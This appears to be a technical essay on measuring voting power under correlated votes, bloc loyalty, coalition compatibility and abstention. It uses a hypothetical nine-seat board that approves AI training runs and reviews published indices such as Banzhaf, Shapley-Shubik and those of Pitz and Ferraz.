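The line itself is not a vote, but its effect has a natural definition: the chance of approval when the line is yes, minus the chance when it is no. For a solid bloc, this is the bloc's Banzhaf measure. With six independent outsiders and a quota of 5, a proposal passes in 57 of 64 cases if three developers vote yes, in 42 if two do, in 22 if one does and in 7 if none does. Switching the line from no to yes raises the chance of three yes votes by c³ − (1 − c)³ and lowers the chance of none by the same amount, which is worth 50/64 each time it matters. It also makes two yes votes more likely than one, by 3c(1 − c)(2c − 1), which is worth 20/64. Added together and simplified,

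effect of the line = (2c − 1)(50 + 10c(1 − c)) / 64.

Finally, one developer's own vote on the board is decisive if the other two agree and the outsiders supply the right number of yes votes (15 ways out of 64), or if the other two disagree and the outsiders split three to three (20 ways). The other two disagree with probability 2c(1 − c), so

bloc member's own decisiveness = (15 + 10c(1 − c)) / 64.

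| Loyalty c | Developers all vote alike | Outsider's power | Effect of the line | Developer's own decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.156 | 0.781 | 0.234 |
| 0.9 | 73% | 0.198 | 0.636 | 0.248 |
| 0.8 | 52% | 0.231 | 0.484 | 0.259 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.273 | 0 | 0.273 |

The first row repeats the figures for a solid bloc and a lone defector, and in the last row every member has the power of an independent voter. At a loyalty of 0.9, the developers split on more than a quarter of proposals. The line loses almost a fifth of its effect, because a defector's vote moves to the other side. Outsiders recover 36% of the power that the solid bloc had taken from them.

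A bloc benefits its members only if they are loyal enough to its line. If the developers set their line by majority vote in a caucus, each developer's vote decides it half the time. At a loyalty of 0.9, a developer's power through the caucus is therefore half of 0.636, or 0.318, compared with 0.273 with no bloc. This advantage disappears when loyalty falls to about 0.84, where the three developers' line has only as much effect as a solid bloc of two.

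The bloc's line might instead come from a trade association that has no seat on the board. Serguei Kaniovski's paper *Voting power as a probability when votes are not independent* excludes this kind of influence from voting power, which it defines as the probability of casting a decisive vote. By that definition the association has no voting power, although its choice of line changes the result 64% of the time. Anyone who wants to know who controls the board therefore needs to know how often the line changes the result, as well as how often each member's vote is decisive.

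The assumption that developers defect independently is convenient but often doubtful, since one developer may be more sceptical than the others. It makes little difference to the line's effect, which depends almost entirely on average loyalty. If one developer defects on 30% of proposals and the other two never do, average loyalty is still 0.9 and the line's effect is 0.641. If all three defect together on 10% of proposals, average loyalty is also 0.9 and the effect is 0.625.

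### A shared probability for each group

Straffin's *Homogeneity, independence, and power indices* offered another way to model a group that mostly agrees. Its two basic assumptions are that members' probabilities of voting yes are either all separate or all the same, and *partial homogeneity* combines them. For every proposal, each group draws its own probability p at random between 0 and 1, and each member of the group votes yes with probability p. Straffin's example was a rule for amending Canada's constitution, where British Columbia and Quebec might act independently while the Atlantic provinces had a common outlook.

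Partial homogeneity involves no line or leader, and the developers vote alike only because they find the same proposals attractive. The correlation between two members' votes allows a comparison with the loyalty model. When each member votes yes half the time, this correlation is the chance that the two agree minus the chance that they disagree. Under a uniform shared probability, two members agree two thirds of the time, so the correlation is 1/3. In the loyalty model, they agree when both follow the line or both defect, and the correlation is (2c − 1)². The two correlations are equal when c is about 0.79.

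At that loyalty, the two models give identical results for the developers. Each developer is decisive with probability 0.260 and each outsider with probability 0.234. The models agree because the group has only three members. If yes and no are equally likely, the joint behaviour of three interchangeable voters depends only on how often they all agree, which the correlation determines.

So far the other six members have voted independently, and that assumption affects the results more than the developers' loyalty does. The next table keeps the developers' shared probability and changes only how the others vote.

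| Assumption about the government and public-interest members | Chance that a developer is decisive |
|---|---|
| All six vote independently | 0.260 |
| Each group of three has its own shared probability | 0.208 |
| All six share one probability, separate from the developers' | 0.143 |
| All six share the developers' probability | 0.111 |

A developer's decisiveness falls by more than half from the top of the table to the bottom, whereas changing the developers' own loyalty from 1/2 to 1 reduced it only from 0.273 to 0.234. Decisiveness also falls in the loyalty model when all three groups have independent lines. If every member has a loyalty of 0.9, a developer is decisive 15% of the time, compared with 25% when the outsiders vote independently. Measuring one bloc's cohesion carefully and assuming that everyone else votes at random therefore probably leaves out the more important factor,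 which is the cohesion of the other voters.

When members have different numbers of votes, correlation can reverse their ranking by voting power. Braham and Steffen (2002), in *Local Monotonicity of Voting Power*, consider six members with 30, 26, 16, 12, 9 and 7 votes and a quota of 51. The largest member votes independently, the next three each vote yes with a shared probability t, and the last two each vote yes with probability 1 − t. The member with 30 votes is then decisive with probability 0.40 and the member with 26 votes with probability 0.47, whereas the Banzhaf measure gives them 0.56 and 0.44. The member with 26 votes gains because its group of three has 54 votes, enough to pass a proposal when everyone else votes no, but only if all three vote yes. That vote has probability 1/12 in this model, compared with 1/64 under independent voting.

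Felsenthal and Machover consider an a priori measure defective if it ranks a member with fewer votes above one with more. Braham and Steffen reply that one can know more than the voting rule before a vote. In their example, a bank's loan sales staff and its risk management staff must both approve a large loan. Each department's staff are likely to vote alike because of their contracts and duties, whoever holds the jobs. Braham and Steffen add that such a division is not a coalition, since it describes how votes are related and doesn't require any agreement.

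Steffen (2002), in *Essays in the Theory of Voting Power*, distinguishes three levels of information that an analyst might use. The first covers only the rule and the weights, the second adds standing roles and long-established divisions, and the third includes knowledge of the individual members. He counts the second level as a priori, and it includes a charter's reservation of seats for developers, governments and public-interest organisations. His argument therefore justifies treating the three groups as groups, but it does not establish how strongly votes within them are correlated, because charters do not specify, for example, that two developers will agree on two thirds of proposals. Steffen suggests varying uncertain assumptions over an interval to see whether the ranking of the members changes.

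The result is different if members choose a point on a scale, such as how strict the conditions on a training run should be. Petróczy and Csató report a model by Kurz and colleagues in which every constituency sends one delegate, who takes the position of its median voter. Opinions are correlated within a constituency and independent between constituencies. As the number of constituencies grows, a delegate's chance of having the decisive position approaches the Shapley-Shubik index. Independence between groups is therefore not enough to justify using the Banzhaf measure.

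### Correlation in larger groups

The shared probability does not have to be uniformly distributed. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (2015), a study of the online voting system of Germany's Pirate Party, points out that both classical indices and most of their successors rely on a uniform distribution. Werner Kirsch's *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond* replaces it with a general "common belief", a random number Z between −1 and 1. Each voter votes yes with probability (1 + Z)/2, so everybody votes yes at Z = 1 and no at Z = −1. The members vote independently if Z is always zero, and the model gives the Shapley-Shubik index if Z is uniform.

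The loyalty model also fits this description. Its Z takes only two values, 2c − 1 when the line is yes and −(2c − 1) when it is no. In every version that treats yes and no alike, the correlation between two votes is the average of Z², so it cannot be negative. Common belief can therefore describe members who agree more often than chance, but not members who tend to oppose each other.

Drawing the shared probability from a beta distribution, a standard family on the interval from 0 to 1, allows the correlation to be set at any chosen level. If both parameters of the distribution equal a, the correlation is 1/(2a + 1). Setting a = 1 gives the uniform distribution. A larger a keeps the probability closer to one half, while a smaller a pushes it towards 0 or 1 and makes the group nearly unanimous more often.

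An urn model gives the same distribution of votes without a shared probability. The urn starts with *a* yes balls and *a* no balls. The first member draws a ball, votes accordingly, and returns it with another of the same kind. Each later member does the same, so each vote makes later votes of the same kind more likely. If the urn starts with one ball of each kind, the second member agrees with the first two thirds of the time, as under the uniform distribution. With two of each, they agree 60% of the time and the correlation is 1/5. The urn suits a committee whose members speak in turn and influence one another, but no one can tell from the final votes alone whether this happened or the members share an outlook and never spoke.

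Mean-field models come from the physics of magnets, and Kirsch has also applied them to voting. They make a pattern of votes more probable the larger its majority, as if each member were pulled towards the average of the others. In a large group, a weak pull leaves most votes almost evenly split, but a pull above a certain strength produces a clear majority for one side.

Once the correlation is fixed, all these models are equivalent for three developers, but not for larger groups. The figures below are for the whole nine-seat board as a single group, with the correlation set at 1/3 in every row except the first.

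| Model | Chance that a member is decisive | Five-to-four votes | Unanimous votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent voting | 0.273 | 49% | 0.4% |
| Line and loyalty, c ≈ 0.79 | 0.054 | 10% | 12% |
| Uniform shared probability, or urn | 0.111 | 20% | 20% |
| Mean-field | 0.100 | 18% | 18% |

Two boards whose pairs of members agree equally often can therefore differ by a factor of two in how often one vote decides the outcome. The loyalty model gives the lowest figure because there is always a line to follow, so members lean the same way on every proposal. Under a uniform shared probability, each member is about as likely to vote yes as no on some proposals, and these produce most of the close votes.

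The difference limits how much one can conclude from a correlation. *The Exact Bias of the Banzhaf Measure of Power* (Kaniovski, 2007) finds that, for simple majority votes by members with equal weights, the error in the Banzhaf measure grows in proportion to the correlation shared by all pairs of members. On the nine-seat board, if votes are related only in pairs, with no further relations among three or more, the chance of being decisive is 0.273 × (1 − 4r), where r is the correlation. At r = 0.1 this gives 0.164. The chance reaches zero at r = 1/4, and above that the model would need negative probabilities, so a board with a correlation of 1/3 must have relations among larger sets of votes. The table shows that these affect the answer.

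Kaniovski and Das (2015), in *Measuring voting power in games with correlated votes using Bahadur's parametrisation*, used a method that can include all these relations. It starts with the probabilities for independent votes and corrects them for correlations between pairs, triples and larger sets of votes. They simulated every possible voting game with up to six players and found that both classical indices, Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik, tend to overestimate a player's chance of being decisive when votes are positively correlated. The Shapley-Shubik index came closer in most scenarios, including the EU Council. They conclude that the Banzhaf measure may be ideal for designing an assembly, and the Shapley-Shubik index better for analysing an existing one.

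The results for the nine-seat board match theirs only when correlation is widespread. If all three groups have a loyalty of 0.9 and independent lines, a developer is decisive with probability 0.150, which is closer to the Shapley-Shubik index of 0.111 than to the Banzhaf measure of 0.273. If only the developers form a bloc, the probability is 0.248, which is much closer to the Banzhaf measure. Correlation can also raise decisiveness under a higher quota. When seven votes were needed, for example, the solid developers' bloc made outsiders more likely to be decisive.

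Correlation also gives members with equal votes unequal power. When loyalty is 0.9 and only the developers are in a bloc, a developer's vote is decisive 25% of the time and an outsider's 20%. Numerical examples in Kaniovski's *Straffin meets Condorcet* (2007) show that correlated votes can distribute power quite differently from independent, evenly balanced votes.

### Zwillinger's teams and leaders

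Zwillinger uses the line-and-loyalty model for what he calls a team, whose leader takes the place of the line. He makes it practical for large bodies with *generating functions*, polynomials in which each power of x stands for a number of yes votes and its coefficient for the probability of that number. An independent member with one vote has the polynomial 1/2 + x/2. If the leader favours a proposal with probability L, the three developers together have

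L(1 − c + cx)³ + (1 − L)(c + (1 − c)x)³.

With L = 1/2 and c = 0.9, this is 0.365 + 0.135x + 0.135x² + 0.365x³. Multiplying it by (1/2 + x/2)⁵, the polynomial for five outsiders, gives the distribution of the bloc's and those outsiders' combined total. The coefficient of x⁴ is the remaining outsider's power, 0.198. Multiplying polynomials saves a great deal of work in a body such as the US Senate, because a hundred senators can vote in 2¹⁰⁰ ways but the polynomial for their total has only 101 terms.

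Zwillinger then measures the team's own power by the votes that are "in play". For each number of votes that the other members might supply, let v be the probability that the team's votes bring the total to the quota. He takes the smaller of v and 1 − v, and averages this value over the possible numbers. His reason is that nobody bargains with a politician whose vote is already certain. If a team will supply the missing votes 99% of the time, only 1% is in play. If it will supply them 60% of the time, 40% is in play.

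Zwillinger concludes that a team has the most power when its members are least predictable (c = 1/2), however the leader leans. This contradicts his own formula. In one of his examples, player A in the game [6; 4, 3, 2, 1] becomes a team of four members with one vote each. If the leader is equally likely to vote either way, the formula gives the team 41.7% of the total power when all four members are loyal and only 18.9% when they vote at random. He seems to have swapped the leader's probability with the members' in his conclusion, since his formula does give high power to a loyal team with an undecided leader.

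The same test on the nine-seat board shows a more basic problem. The figures for votes in play are doubled here to match the Banzhaf measure for a solid bloc.

| Loyalty c | Effect of the line | Votes in play, leader undecided | Votes in play, leader certain to favour approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.781 | 0.781 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.636 | 0.655 | 0.145 |
| 0.8 | 0.484 | 0.556 | 0.298 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.430 | 0.430 |

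When everyone knows the leader's position, Zwillinger's claim holds on this board, and disloyalty raises the team's score from 0 to 0.430. But Zwillinger defines the leader's power as equal to the team's, so the leader still scores 0.430 at c = 1/2, where the members ignore the leader. The score measures how uncertain the team's votes are, which would interest a lobbyist deciding where to spend time, but not whether anyone controls them. The effect of the line does measure control, and it correctly falls to zero at c = 1/2.

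His main application is a 2013 US Senate vote to end debate (cloture), which needs 60 of the 100 votes. The calculation uses 53 Democrats, 45 Republicans and two independents who always vote together, though his text gives the two parties 52 and 46 seats. For loyalty, Zwillinger uses party averages from the previous Congress, which he reports as 94% for Democrats and 84% for Republicans, but he swaps the two figures in the calculation. When the Democratic leader wants cloture and the Republican leader opposes it, he finds that the Democrats have 35% of the power, the Republicans 35% and the two independents 30%. He calls the similarity somewhat surprising.

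The swapped loyalties explain the surprising result. With them, the Democrats can expect about 44.5 votes from their own side and 2.7 from Republican defectors. That is far short of 60, so cloture succeeds only about once in 6,000 attempts. For each party, the votes in play amount to that chance of success, so the two parties tie. The three values are all very small, but dividing each by their total produces sizeable shares.

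With the loyalties as reported, the expected number of votes is 57 before the independents are counted, and cloture succeeds 32% of the time. The shares are then 29% for the Democrats, 48% for the Republicans and 22% for the independents. The effect of the line is easier to interpret. Cloture's chance of success would rise from 32% to almost 100% if the Republican leader switched to supporting it, and fall to almost zero if the Democratic leader switched to opposing it. The Republican leader's choice therefore makes about twice as much difference, mainly because the Democrats cannot reach 60 votes without Republican help.

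### Being decisive, predicting the result and getting one's way

When members vote independently and are equally likely to vote yes or no, a member's chance of being decisive (the Banzhaf measure) also shows how well that member's vote predicts the result. If a member of the nine-seat board has a Banzhaf measure of 0.273, approval is 27.3 percentage points more likely when that member votes yes than when they vote no. The measure also determines the member's success, which is the chance of being on the prevailing side. When votes are correlated, the chance of being decisive no longer determines the other two quantities. The table gives all three for the board with a developers' bloc and six independent outsiders.

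| Loyalty c | Developer is decisive | Difference in approval rate after a developer's yes and no | Developer's success | Outsider's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.234 | 0.781 | 89.1% | 57.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.248 | 0.598 | 79.9% | 59.9% |
| 0.8 | 0.259 | 0.456 | 72.8% | 61.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.273 | 0.273 | 63.7% | 63.7% |

As loyalty increases, a developer's vote decides the result slightly less often but predicts it much better. A yes vote from one developer is evidence that the other two also voted yes, and their votes help to pass the proposal. Someone who saw only the board's voting record could easily mistake this correlation for personal influence. At a loyalty of 0.9, approval is 60 percentage points more common after a developer votes yes, but changing that one vote would alter the result only a quarter of the time.

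A participant can succeed even with no influence. Suppose an industry observer attends the board without a vote and agrees with the developers' line 90% of the time, as the developers themselves do. The board's decision matches the observer's opinion on 75.5% of proposals, while a government member with a full vote gets the preferred result on only 59.9%. All of the observer's success is what this literature calls luck, which means getting the preferred result without having decided it. In a model of correlated votes, Stefan Klößner finds that a voter with no power does best when the others decide by simple majority.

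For a group choosing how to vote, success may still be the right thing to maximise. *The Winner-Take-All Dilemma* (2022), which studies how groups should divide their voting weight between two alternatives, treats each group's aim as equivalent to maximising the probability that a member gets the preferred result. A developer who cares about training runs rather than influence for its own sake would reason the same way. But success is a poor measure of who controls a board, since it can rise simply because other people have come to agree.

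One problem with measuring influence by the chance of being decisive is that votes can be related in such a way that nobody is ever decisive. Beisbart (2007) discusses this objection, raised by Machover, in *Measuring Influence under Probability Models with Dependent Votes*. If the nine-seat board were always unanimous, changing one vote would never alter a decision, and every member would have a measure of zero although the nine votes together produced every result. Three solid blocs are a similar case, since no single defector can change the outcome, yet each member is on the prevailing side 75% of the time. Beisbart answers with a hierarchy of measures that extends the usual chance of being decisive and describes a voter's influence in more detail. *Measuring Influence for Dependent Voters* (Bovens and Beisbart, 2007) likewise generalises the Banzhaf measure by dropping its assumptions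 of independence and even odds.

One difficulty is deciding what to hold fixed when imagining a different vote. If a developer defects while the caucus line and the other eight votes stay the same, the relevant figure is 0.248 at a loyalty of 0.9. If the developer persuades the caucus to change its line, the other two developers usually change their votes too, and the figure is 0.636. Both are real actions a developer could take, but a correlation between votes does not show which is possible, because two developers who follow the same instructions can have the same voting records as two who independently share an opinion.

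When votes are correlated, a member's decisiveness also depends on how it votes. With a quota of 7 and independent voting, a developer is decisive on 10.9% of proposals whether it votes yes or no. With a developers' bloc at a loyalty of 0.9, it is decisive on 18.9% of the proposals it supports and only 4.9% of those it opposes. When a developer votes yes, its colleagues probably do the same, which brings the number of yes votes close to seven. A developer in such a bloc is therefore much more likely to be able to stop an approval by breaking with colleagues who vote yes than to rescue a failed application by breaking with colleagues who vote no.

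## What if some blocs rarely vote on the same side?

Some blocs may rarely vote together, even when every member follows the bloc line. Suppose the developers, governments and public-interest organisations on the nine-seat board each form a solid bloc of three votes, and any two blocs can pass a proposal. The standard indices treat the three possible pairs alike, so each bloc has a Banzhaf measure of 1/2 and a Shapley-Shubik index of 1/3. But the developers and the public-interest organisations may find it much harder to agree with each other than with the governments. This is a question of *compatibility* between blocs, which is separate from loyalty within them.

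*Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices* (Pitz and Ferraz, 2026) adds compatibility to both standard indices. An analyst first gives every possible set S of members a score κ(S), which is high if those members could plausibly work together and zero if they could not. Pitz and Ferraz call this score cohesion, but it measures how well different blocs get on, not how well any one bloc holds together.

### From scores to power

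To find member i's power, take each set S of the other members and add i to it, which makes the set S ∪ {i}. In the Banzhaf version,

probability of S = κ(S ∪ {i})ᵇ / (sum of κ(T ∪ {i})ᵇ over all sets T of other members).

A member's power is the total probability of the sets in which it is decisive. When the exponent b is 0, every set is equally likely, as in the ordinary Banzhaf measure. A larger b shifts probability towards the sets with the highest scores.

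The Shapley version multiplies each term by w(s), the usual Shapley-Shubik weight for a set of s members, so that

probability of S = w(s) κ(S ∪ {i})ᵇ / (sum of w(t) κ(T ∪ {i})ᵇ over all sets T of other members),

where s and t are the numbers of members in S and T. The members' results no longer add up to 1 once the scores differ, so Pitz and Ferraz divide each by the total.

In their example, A has 45% of the votes, B 35% and C 20%, and a proposal needs 51%, so any two members can pass it. A is politically isolated. The pair A and B scores 0.2, A and C 0.05, and B and C 0.9. Let each member alone score 1, and let all three together score 0.05, like their least compatible pair. The Shapley weights are 1/3 for no other members, 1/6 for one and 1/3 for two. A is decisive when exactly one other member joins it, so at b = 1 its power before the final division is

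(0.2 + 0.05)/6 ÷ (1/3 + 0.25/6 + 0.05/3) = 0.106.

The same calculation gives B 0.344 and C 0.311, and dividing by the total of 0.762 gives the shares in the table.

| Member | Votes | Either version, b = 0 | Banzhaf version, b = 1 | Shapley version, b = 1 | Shapley version, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 0.333 | 0.163 | 0.140 | 0.034 |
| B | 35% | 0.333 | 0.434 | 0.451 | 0.491 |
| C | 20% | 0.333 | 0.403 | 0.409 | 0.475 |

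The member with the most votes has the least power. The score for all three together hardly affects this. At b = 1, A's power stays between 0.126 and 0.141 for any score from 0 to 1.

### What the axioms establish

Pitz and Ferraz derive both formulas from axioms. Linearity is a standard condition on how an index treats combinations of games, and the dummy axiom gives no power to a member who never affects the result. Together they make a member's power a weighted sum over the sets in which it is decisive. Under symmetry, the members' names don't matter, so b must be the same for everyone. Scale invariance means that multiplying every score by the same number changes nothing, and monotonicity means that a member gains power when a set in which it is decisive becomes more compatible.

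The remaining axioms differ between the two versions. In the Banzhaf version, *cohesion regularity* makes the odds between two sets equal to the ratio of their scores raised to some power, and a benchmark axiom restores the ordinary Banzhaf measure when all scores are equal. In the Shapley version, *size-cohesion separability* makes a set's probability proportional to a size weight times a power of its score, and a calibration axiom fixes the size weights by requiring the ordinary Shapley index when all scores are equal.

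Regularity and separability already imply the power form in the theorems. Pitz and Ferraz acknowledge that scale invariance adds no logical force once these two axioms are in place, that the Banzhaf benchmark is redundant, and that the uniqueness proofs never use monotonicity. They checked their results in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. This is good evidence that the formulas follow from the axioms, but not that real coalitions form this way. Replacing κᵇ with κ + κ², for example, would also favour compatible sets, but the two axioms exclude it by assumption. Under looser axioms, scale invariance would exclude it instead, because with κ + κ², multiplying every score by the same number would change the odds between sets.

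The axioms also do not determine the value of b. Doubling b has the same effect as squaring every score, so b has no meaning until the analyst has settled the scores. That applies even to b = 1, which Pitz and Ferraz treat as the natural benchmark.

### Scores from left-right positions

A board of nine independent members has 511 possible coalitions to score, so in practice analysts need a shortcut. In *Zur Messung von Fraktionsmacht* ("On measuring the power of parliamentary groups"), Lempp and Pitz (2017) placed German parties on a left-right scale from 0 to 1 and scored each coalition as 1 minus the distance between its leftmost and rightmost parties. Their index adds up the scores of the coalitions in which a party is decisive, whereas the Banzhaf measure counts those coalitions.

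Lempp and Pitz wanted to correct results that looked wrong to anyone who followed German politics. After the 2013 election, the normalised Banzhaf index gave the centre-left SPD, with 193 seats, the same 0.167 as the left-wing Die Linke, with 64, and the Greens, with 63. Weighting by distance gave the SPD 0.182, Die Linke 0.155 and the Greens 0.179. Most of the correction came from a cut-off that removed implausible coalitions, after which the SPD had 0.250, Die Linke 0.119 and the Greens 0.246. Lempp and Pitz define the cut-off as a distance of 0.7, which no two of these parties reach. But in their tables they drop coalitions that score below 0.7, meaning those whose most distant members are more than 0.3 apart, so the improvement came from a much stricter rule than the one they define.

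Pitz and Ferraz apply the Shapley version to the Bundestag elected in February 2025, where a majority needs 316 seats. They take party positions from a 2019 expert survey that uses a scale from 0 to 10, and score each coalition as 1/(1 + distance between its two furthest-apart parties). The conservative CDU/CSU is 2.52 points from the SPD and 3.10 from the far-right AfD, so its coalitions with each score 0.284 and 0.244, respectively. In a second scenario, they give a score of zero to every coalition that includes the AfD and any other party, because the other parties refuse to govern with it.

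| Party | Seats | Shapley-Shubik index | Ideology only, b = 1 | AfD excluded, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | 208 | 0.400 | 0.436 | 0.545 |
| AfD | 152 | 0.233 | 0.222 | 0 |
| SPD | 120 | 0.233 | 0.229 | 0.319 |
| Greens | 85 | 0.067 | 0.057 | 0.065 |
| Die Linke | 64 | 0.067 | 0.057 | 0.071 |

Excluding the AfD changes the results a great deal, while ideology alone has little effect. The CDU/CSU's share of total power rises from 0.400 to 0.436, but the total itself shrinks. Before the final division by that total, the CDU/CSU's power falls from 0.400 to 0.225. It falls because a party on its own scores 1 and no majority scores above 0.284, so much of the probability moves to parties standing alone.

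The spatial index that Guillermo Owen and Lloyd Shapley published in 1989 gives each member a position in a political space and each issue a direction through that space. Members join the yes side in order of their position along that direction. On a single left-right line, only two orders are possible. From the left, Die Linke, the Greens and the SPD join first with 269 seats between them, and the CDU/CSU then completes the majority. From the right, the AfD joins first with 152 seats, and the CDU/CSU again completes the majority. The CDU/CSU therefore has an index of 1 and every other party has zero.

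*Negative Representation and Instability in Democratic Elections* (2018) cites Stefano Benati and Giuseppe Vittucci Marzetti's explanation that this extreme concentration arises because the model is deterministic and gives almost every order a probability of zero. In *Voting power on a graph connected political space* (2021), Benati and Vittucci Marzetti apply a less drastic approach to the EU Council. They link members who hold the same or neighbouring positions on the line, and compute the Banzhaf and Shapley indices for voting restricted by those links. Pitz and Ferraz's scores are more flexible, since they can make a coalition unlikely without ruling it out, but someone has to choose the scores.

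### How much depends on the analyst

Pitz and Ferraz argue that small changes in the parties' positions would not alter the direction of their results. However, changing the units of the scale can alter it. Dividing all the positions by 10, so that the same survey runs from 0 to 1, reduces the CDU/CSU to 0.410 and puts the AfD (0.232) ahead of the SPD (0.230). Scale invariance does not prevent this, because it applies to the scores and not to the distances used to calculate them.

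The formula also gives Die Linke more power than the Greens, even though, with the AfD excluded, each is decisive only in the coalition they form together with the CDU/CSU. The difference arises because the Greens are closer to the SPD. The Greens and the SPD have only 205 seats together, but their high score of 0.725 takes probability away from the coalition in which the Greens are decisive. A party thus loses power by getting on well with a partner that can't provide a majority. Lempp and Pitz's simpler index avoids this because it adds up scores only where a party is decisive.

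Setting a party's scores to zero can give a different result from removing the party from the calculation. If the AfD were removed and the threshold stayed at 316, the CDU/CSU would have a Shapley-Shubik index of 7/12, or 0.583. Pitz and Ferraz describe their b = 0 result as the index of this reduced game, but they report 0.522 because their size weights still assume five parties.

Their historical example shows how directly the scores can determine the result. After the 1980 German election, any two of the CDU/CSU, the SPD and the liberal FDP together had a majority, so each had a Shapley-Shubik index of 1/3. In 1982, the FDP left its government with the SPD for one with the CDU/CSU. Pitz and Ferraz represent this by moving the FDP from 5.5 to 6.5 on the scale, with the SPD at 3 and the CDU/CSU at 7. The SPD's index falls from 0.285 to 0.218, and they say that the framework makes sense of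 the change of government. But they chose the size of the move themselves and dated it by an FDP policy paper from September 1982, when the old coalition was breaking up. The calculation therefore puts the realignment into numbers but gives no independent evidence of why it happened. Pitz and Ferraz acknowledge that they take the scores as given, although these result from parties' strategies and internal debates.

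The analyst also decides what counts as one bloc. In the French National Assembly elected in 2024, a majority needs 289 seats. If the far-right RN and the whole left-wing alliance are ruled out as partners, the other groups have only 243 seats, so no majority is possible and every power index is zero. Pitz and Ferraz then split the alliance and exclude only the RN and LFI, the alliance's radical party. The remaining groups have 367 seats, and the moderate left has the most power among them, with an index of 0.384. A bloc that seems incompatible as a whole may include compatible members, so one moderate public-interest member could make a majority possible on an oversight board.

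### Governing together and voting the same way

A party excluded from coalitions can still affect the result of a vote. If the CDU/CSU supports a bill and the SPD, the Greens and Die Linke oppose it, the bill has 208 votes, and the AfD can raise that to 360 without anyone negotiating with it. The AfD is decisive in 6 of the 16 ways in which the other four parties can vote, so its Banzhaf measure is 0.375, the same as the SPD's. An index of zero may be a fair estimate of the AfD's chance of entering a government, but not of its effect on individual votes.

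The formulas suit forming coalitions better than voting on yes-or-no ballots. In effect, they give the chance that a member is decisive when it votes yes, in a model where only the compatibility of the yes voters matters. In the three-member example, A and C almost never vote yes together. But when only B votes yes, A and C both vote no, and that division gets the full score of 1. In the Banzhaf version at b = 1, A and C are therefore at least ten times as likely to vote no together as to vote yes together. This is reasonable for forming a government, because the parties left out don't have to cooperate. But on a yes-or-no ballot, two blocs that rarely vote on the same side should rarely vote no together either.

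Lempp and Pitz say that the anomalies they set out to correct mainly concern the period when parties are forming a coalition. Jané Ballarín (2023) offers another index for a similar purpose, forming stable coalitions to run a government or a company board. An oversight board faces a similar problem when it must agree on a package, such as a two-year programme of inspections, licence conditions and spending, that will collapse unless the same majority keeps supporting it. Suppose the governments have a score of 0.6 with each of the other two blocs, while the developers and the public-interest organisations score only 0.1 together, as do all three blocs. At b = 1, the Shapley version gives the governments 0.422 and the other two blocs 0.289 each. Either of the other blocs would need the governments as a partner, and equal indices of 1/3 would not reflect this. The exact figures are only as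 reliable as the scores used to calculate them, so the board's designers should try a range of scores.

In a single ballot on one training run, however, the blocs only have to vote, and they can vote the same way for opposite reasons. The developers might reject an application because its safety conditions are too strict, and the public-interest organisations because the conditions are too lax. If the other two blocs refused all cooperation with the developers, the developers would score zero on Pitz and Ferraz's index. But they would settle every ballot on which the governments and the public-interest organisations disagreed, which is half of all ballots under independent voting.

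For ballots of this kind, the rates at which blocs vote alike are more useful than compatibility scores, and the board can calculate them from its own voting record. With three solid blocs and a quota of 5, each bloc is decisive exactly when the other two disagree. If the developers and the public-interest organisations vote alike on 20% of applications, and the governments vote with each of them on 60%, then the governments are decisive on 80% of applications and each of the other blocs on 40%.

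## How do abstention and absence change voting power?

The calculations so far assumed that every member votes yes or no. In most real bodies, members can also abstain, so a proposal may need yes votes from a majority of all members or only a majority of the votes cast. Under the first rule, an abstention has the same effect as a no. Under the second, abstentions can lower the number of yes votes needed. On the nine-seat board, a proposal still needs five yes votes after one abstention, but only four after two. A yes-or-no model cannot distinguish these rules because they give the same result whenever everybody votes.

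Suppose a board has three members, and each is equally likely to vote yes, vote no or abstain. The members could also be the three solid blocs of the nine-seat board, where two blocs are needed to reach five yes votes. The table shows what one member's vote can do for each of the nine combinations of the other two members' choices.

| Votes of the other two | Cases | If yes votes must outnumber no votes | If the proposal needs two yes votes |
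|---|---|---|---|
| Both yes | 1 | Passes anyway | Passes anyway |
| One yes, one abstains | 2 | Passes unless the member votes no | Passes only if the member votes yes |
| One yes, one no | 2 | Passes only if the member votes yes | Passes only if the member votes yes |
| Both abstain | 1 | Passes only if the member votes yes | Fails anyway |
| One abstains, one no | 2 | Fails anyway | Fails anyway |
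| Both no | 1 | Fails anyway | Fails anyway |

When members can abstain, a member's choice between yes and no decides the result in 5/9 of cases under the first rule and 4/9 under the second. If they can only vote yes or no, the figure is 1/2 under both rules. The difference between 5/9 and 4/9 comes from the case in which both other members abstain, because a single yes vote then passes the proposal under the first rule but not under the second.

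### What counts as decisive with three options

In *Ternary Voting Games*, Felsenthal and Machover (1996) treated abstention as a separate option. A ternary voting game specifies the result for every division of the members into yes voters, abstainers and no voters. The conditions on yes-or-no rules still apply, so a member who moves from no to abstention, or from abstention to yes, never turns approval into rejection.

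With three options, a member can change their vote by one step or by two. Felsenthal and Machover call a member decisive if lowering their support by one step, from yes to abstention or from abstention to no, would turn approval into rejection. Freixas and Palacios (2008), in *Probabilistic power indices for games with abstention*, consider a broader definition that includes any change of vote in either direction. They prove that both definitions give the same Banzhaf measure when the three options are equally likely. When the other members' votes are fixed, if the proposal passes with the member's yes and fails with their no, the result must change at exactly one of the two steps. Counting single steps therefore finds each such case once. The measure is the number of these cases divided by 3ⁿ⁻¹, the number of ways the other n − 1 members can vote.

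An analyst has to include both steps, however. On the three-member board, if yes votes must outnumber no votes, moving from yes to abstention changes the result in 3/9 of cases, and moving from abstention to no changes it in another 2/9. If the proposal needs two yes votes, the first step changes the result in 4/9 of cases and the second never does. Someone who looked only at the first step would wrongly conclude that members have more power when a proposal needs two yes votes.

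Freixas and Lucchetti (2014), in *Power in voting rules with abstention*, recommend reporting separate numbers for the step between yes and abstention and the step between abstention and no, because some members are better placed to pass proposals and others to defeat them. In one of their examples, a yes from either A or B passes a proposal unless C votes no. A yes from C has the same effect as an abstention, as does a no from A or B. A and B each have a measure of 4/9, all from the first step, while C has 5/9, all from the second.

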